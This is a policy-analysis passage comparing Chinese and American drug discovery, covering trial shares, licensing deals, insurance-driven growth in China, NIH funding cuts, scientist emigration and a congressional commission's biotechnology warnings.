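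Total research spending, public and private, is a better guide to the trend. In 2023 it was $781 billion in China and $823 billion in the United States. Over the previous four years, it had grown by 8.9% a year in China and 4.7% in the United States. At those rates, China would have moved ahead in 2025. But these totals include research on cars, telephones and weapons, so they don't measure how much either country spends on drug discovery.

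China also supports its drug companies by buying their products. Its public insurance system now generates more than 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) a year in sales of drugs whose prices it has negotiated, four times the level of five years ago, according to Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026). These sales don't appear in research budgets, but they may have done more for Chinese drug development than any laboratory grant.

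### New drugs and trials by country

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that Chinese companies took 827 new drug candidates into human trials for the first time in 2025, or 47.4% of the world total. The count comes from PharmCube, a Chinese data company. The research firm GlobalData gives China a much lower share of all drugs in development, 20% compared with 40% for the United States, according to GaBI Online's *China now accounts for 20% of global drug development* (2026).

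Both figures can be right because PharmCube counts the drugs that entered trials in one year, while GlobalData counts all projects under way, including those from years when China did little. If Chinese companies keep supplying close to half of the drugs entering trials, their share of all projects under way will keep rising. PharmCube may also be better at finding Chinese drugs than foreign ones.

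Of the remaining figures in the table, those on trials and patents come from ITIF's *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026). The count of companies comes from the data firm Citeline, as reported in Li's *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals* (2026).

| Measure | China | United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering human trials for the first time, 2025 | 47% | No figure | Counts a near-copy the same as a breakthrough |
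| Trials of the most innovative drugs, 2025 | 30% | 33% | Depends on who decides what is innovative |
| All drugs in development | 20% | 40% | Slow to change |
| Companies developing drugs, 2026 | 19% | 41% | Counts a tiny start-up the same as Pfizer |
| International patent applications published in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, 2025 | 4,595 | 7,431 | Many applications never become patents |

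The American share of companies rose from 39% to 41% in a year, while China's rose from 17% to 19%, so the combined share of all other countries must have fallen.

None of these measures shows whether the drugs work. The strongest evidence of quality comes from individual medicines. Zanubrutinib, an FDA-approved leukaemia pill from a Chinese company, was safer and more effective than the established drug ibrutinib in a direct comparison. In a Chinese lung cancer trial, the antibody ivonescimab held the disease back for longer than pembrolizumab, one of the world's best-selling cancer drugs. Two drugs are too few to judge the average quality of Chinese medicines, but they show that Chinese companies do more than make cheap copies.

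Broader evidence on novelty comes from *From Free Rider to Innovator* (2026), in which the economists Panle Jia Barwick, Hongyuan Xia and Tianli Xia sorted clinical trials by how new each drug's mechanism was and checked the result with two other methods. They report that China's most novel trials grew by 49% to 123% relative to America's, depending on the method. The wide range shows how hard novelty is to measure.

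China's government doesn't yet claim to lead in first-in-class drugs, which are the first to act on a disease in a new way. Its plan for 2026 to 2030, issued in September, aims to raise the country's share of these drugs to at least 25%, which suggests that the share is now lower.

#### Evidence that points the other way

IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) shows that American and Japanese sponsors started more trials in 2025 than the year before, while Chinese and European sponsors started fewer. People who warn about China seldom quote these figures. New drugs also still reach Americans sooner than most other people. Companies launched 79 new active substances somewhere in the world in 2025 and 53 in the United States.

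A one-year fall in Chinese trial starts may be a blip. Kartal Allen (2026), in *Clinical Trials Day 2026 Q1 study trends*, reports that China accounted for a third of the trials that began in the first quarter of 2026, and that its number of trials was 6.5% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.3% growth worldwide. IQVIA sorts trials by the location of the sponsor's headquarters, which may also explain some of the difference. Still, if America's troubles were contributing to China's growth, one would not expect Chinese trial starts to have fallen during the first year of the NIH squeeze.

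Europe's record is worse. Western Europe still hosts more trial activity than any other region, with 27% of the world total by IQVIA's measure, but its use as a trial location fell by 17% between 2019 and 2025. Larger research budgets have not prevented this decline, because companies choose trial sites for their cost, speed and supply of patients, and Horizon Europe does little to improve any of these.

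### What the licensing boom shows

Western drug companies now buy a large share of their new candidates from China. In a typical deal, the buyer pays some money upfront for the right to develop and sell a drug outside China, and promises much more if the drug passes its trials and sells well. Bayer recently agreed to pay Hansoh Pharma $150 million upfront for an experimental cancer drug, with up to $3.1 billion to follow.

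These promises make up most of the headline totals. PharmCube put the value of China's outbound deals at $135.7 billion in 2025, up from $51.9 billion the year before. But Valencia reports in *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025* that only $7.0 billion of that was upfront. Since most drugs fail, the Chinese companies will never receive most of the other 95%.

Upfront payments are a better measure, and they have also grown quickly. The research firm Evaluate counted 42 deals worth $1.1 billion upfront in 2022 and 93 deals worth $5.6 billion upfront in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026). The average upfront payment more than tripled, from $52 million in 2022 to $172 million in early 2026. This increase suggests that buyers want more than low prices.

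The boom continued in 2026. China's industry ministry reported more than $100 billion in out-licensing deals for the first half of the year, according to Xinhua's *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1* (2026). By the end of September the total was about $130 billion. If the two figures are comparable, deals slowed sharply in the third quarter.

China is strongest in a few complex kinds of medicine. Evaluate finds that Chinese companies originated 48% of the bispecific antibodies (which bind two targets at once) in trials. Chinese products also feature in 51% of trials of antibody-drug conjugates, which carry a poison to a tumour. A Western company that wants either kind of drug will probably consider Chinese ones.

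Chinese companies sell the foreign rights in these deals partly because they are weak at running global trials, dealing with foreign regulators and marketing, experts say in Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs’ Int’l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress* (2026). AstraZeneca and two American companies, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb, have each committed more than $16 billion to Chinese partnerships since the start of 2025, according to Fidler (2025), in *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here*. If the drugs from those partnerships succeed, these three companies will sell them abroad.

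American start-ups are the more likely losers from Chinese competition. They often hope to find a promising molecule, take it through a first trial and sell it to a big drug maker. Chinese companies now offer the same buyers similar molecules, often sooner and for less. Many of these start-ups grew out of NIH-funded laboratories, so this competition could reduce the commercial return on American public research even if the research stays excellent.

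Some American executives take comfort in the belief that their country still leads in basic science and in discovering new mechanisms. Mark Lansdell of Evaluate calls this "a little bit hubristic" and sees no reason why Chinese scientists can't do the same, since their industry only started later.

### Where the AI drug companies are

AI drug discovery has always been spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs come from London, and the first AI-designed drug in human trials was British and Japanese. Insilico, which has research facilities in Hong Kong, first tested rentosertib's benefits in Chinese patients. The United States has Lila, Recursion, Generate:Biomedicines, Schrödinger and Iambic, along with NVIDIA, whose chips most of the others use.

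Nobody in this debate cites a reliable count of AI-discovered drugs by country, and one would be hard to make. Companies such as Insilico operate on several continents, so their drugs are difficult to assign to one country. Counting by the location of first trials would also mislead, because companies of every nationality go abroad for a quick first test in people. A London company might train its model on American chips, test the molecule in Australia and sell the drug to a firm in New Jersey.

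Zhang (2026) reports in *Can AI collaborations power China's next wave of blockbuster drug deals?* that Chinese drug makers are turning to AI-designed candidates in the hope of more licensing deals. They have a clear advantage because China can start human trials quickly, which will let them get more out of the same software.

### What caused China's rise

In 2010 China hosted less than 8% of the world's clinical trials, but by 2020 it was starting more than either the United States or Europe. Barwick and colleagues offer the best evidence on the causes of this growth, and they attribute most of it to health insurance. The sharp change came in 2016 and 2017, just after China rewrote the list of drugs that its public insurance covers.

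The insurance scheme covers more than 95% of the population, but before 2016 it paid mainly for cheap generic drugs. Patients who wanted a new medicine usually had to pay for it themselves, which few could afford. The government then began offering drug companies a deal: if they cut a drug's price by 50% to 60%, the scheme would cover it almost everywhere.

After a drug was added to the list, its sales volume rose by 350% on average, which more than made up for the lower price. For example, a company that had been selling 100 packs at $10 each, for $1,000, would sell 450 packs at $4.50 after a 55% price cut and take in $2,025. This matches the economists' finding that revenue rose by about 100% on average. For cancer drugs, it rose by 500%.

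To test whether insurance drove the growth in trials, they compared 332 categories of disease. Trials multiplied in categories where the scheme added many drugs, such as lung and liver cancer, but didn't increase after 2015 in categories where it added none. That difference is hard to explain by anything that helped the whole industry at once, such as better universities or general enthusiasm for biotechnology.

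For cancer, the largest field, the economists attribute 43% of the growth in trials between 2016 and 2024 to the insurance reform, 24% to growing scientific knowledge and the arrival of trained scientists combined, and less than 1% to other policies. About a third of the growth is unexplained.

#### Faster approvals, returning scientists and subsidies

Other accounts put more weight on regulation. ITIF reports that the wait for permission to begin a human trial in China fell from 501 days to 87, and that the country's many patients and trial centres speed up the trials themselves. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that China's 2015 reform of drug approvals attracted innovative new companies. Barwick and colleagues accept that faster permission helped, but estimate that it raised the number of trials by only about 8%.

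Scientists who returned from abroad also contributed. China's Thousand Talents Program has recruited more than 7,000 scientists and entrepreneurs since 2008, about 1,400 of them in the life sciences. Many founders of leading Chinese drug companies trained or started their careers in the United States or Europe, and some returning scientists trained in NIH-funded laboratories. The number of returnees grew steadily, so it can't explain the sudden jump in 2016, but without them there might have been few companies able to respond to the new market.

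ITIF also stresses subsidies and the theft of trade secrets. It cites Stanford research estimating that subsidies make up about a fifth of all research spending in China. Barwick and colleagues found that trials grew just as fast outside the pilot cities of the "Made in China 2025" industrial programme as inside them. This is good evidence against the programme as the cause of the growth, but weaker evidence against subsidies in general, because provinces and cities across the country provide them.

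If this explanation is right, China caught up mainly by creating a large group of paying customers and making trials easier to start, rather than by copying the NIH. Companies then developed the drugs. The United States can't get the same boost from creating a market, because it already has the world's most lucrative one, but it could copy the faster trials, as Teslo and Chertman want.

### What the US cuts could explain

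Most of China's gain came before the American funding disputes of 2025. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) reports in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) that Chinese companies launched 3% of the world's clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. Congress raised the NIH's budget in most of those years.

Drugs that entered trials in 2025 or 2026 also depend on biological research done much earlier. In the worst case for the United States, American companies would bear the whole 4.5% loss of drug candidates that CBO expects from a permanent 10% funding cut, and the US share of drugs in development would fall from 40% to about 37%. China's share of the world's trials rose by 25 percentage points in ten years, so even a permanent 10% cut would have a small effect compared with the changes already under way.

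The earlier losses of staff and start-ups would weaken the United States regardless of what China did. These losses help other countries most directly when scientists move their laboratories abroad.

### Scientists who leave

Surveys and job applications suggest that many scientists will leave the United States, but they may overstate the number. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked American scientists whether they were thinking of leaving the country, and 75% of more than 1,600 respondents said they were. *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K.* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that *Nature* also found that US scientists sent nearly a third more applications for jobs abroad in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before. But the people who answer such a poll are likely to be those who are most upset, and considering a move takes no effort. Applying for a job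 takes some effort, but one scientist can send many applications.

The Associated Press looked for actual moves in October 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, found that there is no way to measure the national total. The available evidence consists of pieces that don't add up to one:

- More than half of the states have lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, according to a business coalition that campaigns for research funding. A state counts whether it lost one scientist or a hundred.
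- Physicists who earned doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. This is a count of real departures, but physicists seldom discover drugs.
- Early-career biomedical scientists were about 20 percentage points less likely to say in March 2025 that they would stay than they remembered being six months earlier. They are the right group, but this measures intentions, and memory is unreliable.

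Funding delays can lead scientists to leave the United States. The biologists James Letts and Maria Maldonado left the University of California, Davis, for Monash University in Australia after they had to lay off a staff scientist while waiting for stalled grant money. Halley Froehlich, who studies seafood and climate change, took about $3 million in guaranteed funding over five years from Finland. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Berkeley to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yaghi's move is the most striking for AI in science, but Ramakrishnan doesn't give his reasons, and grants may not have been among them.

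ITIF estimates that NIH money supports more than 300,000 researchers, so if 300 emigrated, the country would lose about 0.1 percent of them. Their departure could still matter disproportionately, because foreign universities try to recruit the best people and a leading scientist often brings a team. But Europe doesn't have enough positions for a mass migration, and many scientists who give up on federal grants move to American companies instead.

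The loss of students may matter more than emigration. Major research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier. Counts of scientists who left don't include people who never started a doctorate. Unless admissions recover, the country will have fewer new biologists in the early 2030s, when companies may want more of them to test AI predictions.

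### The commission's warning

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in 2022 to advise it on biotechnology and national security. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs it. After two years of work and more than 1,800 consultations, the commission concluded in April 2025 that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance". It warned that the United States risked falling behind for good unless it acted within three years, and recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years.

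That is a much stronger warning than Powell's, but it isn't mainly about the NIH. The $15 billion comes to $3 billion a year, about 6% of the NIH's budget, and the commission mainly wants to draw private capital into biotechnology. It proposes an investment fund for start-ups, factories where companies can test large-scale production, simpler regulation and a shared store of biological data. It also complains that federal research spending has fallen from nearly 2% of the economy in the 1960s to 0.6%. But it complains as much about paperwork and timid grant-making, so its view of how the money is spent is close to Kratsios's.

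In its review of 2025, NSCEB counted 21 of its proposed provisions signed into law and said the White House had acted on nine recommendations. But NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026), published in June, found that the United States still had no national biotechnology strategy and that none of the three factories announced under a $400 million programme was operating. China's new five-year plan, meanwhile, called for a national system of data for training AI, similar to the one the commission had urged Congress to build.

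The three-year deadline is hard to defend for medicine, because drugs take so long to develop that very little Congress does before April 2028 could change which country's medicines reach patients by then. The claim that a lost lead may never return is even weaker, and the commission's own figures contradict it. China's share of trials rose from 3% to 28% in a decade, which shows that a country far behind can gain ground on a much richer leader.

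The deadline makes more sense if AI is about to change biology suddenly. The commission expects a "ChatGPT moment" after which the country that got there second could never catch up, and von Maltzahn said something similar in Aspen. But ChatGPT's rivals, including several Chinese ones, caught up within a couple of years, so the comparison suggests a short lead.

### Whether drug discovery is a race

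The main objection to treating drug discovery as a race, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is that patients benefit from a new drug wherever it was made. Americans with leukaemia take zanubrutinib, which Chinese scientists developed, and they would be worse off if those scientists had failed. On this view, a richer and more inventive China is good news, because more laboratories are looking for cures and everyone can use what they find.

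BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* makes a related criticism, tracing the commission's zero-sum view to the premise that China is turning science into a weapon. That premise leads the commission to pair help for American companies with measures to slow China down. A rule that keeps American money out of Chinese biotechnology might weaken a rival, but it might also delay a good cancer drug for patients. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* argues that policy needs to treat each part of biotechnology separately. That seems right, since a drug ingredient, a gene database and a cancer antibody raise different dangers.

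However, the benefits of foreign discoveries don't spread automatically. Of the 79 new substances that companies launched in 2025, 30 went on sale only in China. Some will reach other countries later, but others may never do so, either because nobody runs the trials that foreign regulators want or because similar drugs already exist there.

The commission replies first that China could cut off supply. In its example, Shanghai researchers cure cancer and Beijing withholds the drug during a crisis over Taiwan. This is less likely than it sounds because a Western company usually holds the license outside China and could, given time, make the drug elsewhere. A shortage in the first year would still kill people. The danger is greatest for products that China both invents and makes. In one trade survey, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies used Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing.

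The United States already depends on China for old medicines. In May 2026 testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned that Beijing could exploit its hold over key drug ingredients in a crisis (FDD, 2026). The extent of the dependence is uncertain. The commission states in one place that the United States imports up to 90% of some common medicines, such as ibuprofen, from China, and in another that China supplied at most 28% of US imports of active ingredients between 2014 and 2022. Both could be true, since the first figure covers only a few cheap drugs and the second covers all imported active ingredients.

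Dependence on foreign drug supplies is a manufacturing problem. Ibuprofen has been on sale for more than half a century, and university research grants will not bring its production back to the United States. Stockpiles and contracts with several suppliers would do far more to secure the supply, and Congress could pay for them without changing the NIH's budget. Research grants are worth defending, but the supply argument is the wrong evidence for them.

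The argument about industry applies better to the grants. A country that discovers drugs gets companies, skilled jobs and tax revenue along with the medicines, and its doctors gain early experience with new treatments. These benefits partly come at other countries' expense, because a start-up in Suzhou that wins a contract with Pfizer takes it from a competitor. They matter a good deal to Massachusetts, but for most Americans they matter less than whether the drug exists. A policy that protected the industry by keeping out better Chinese medicines would put the less important benefit first.
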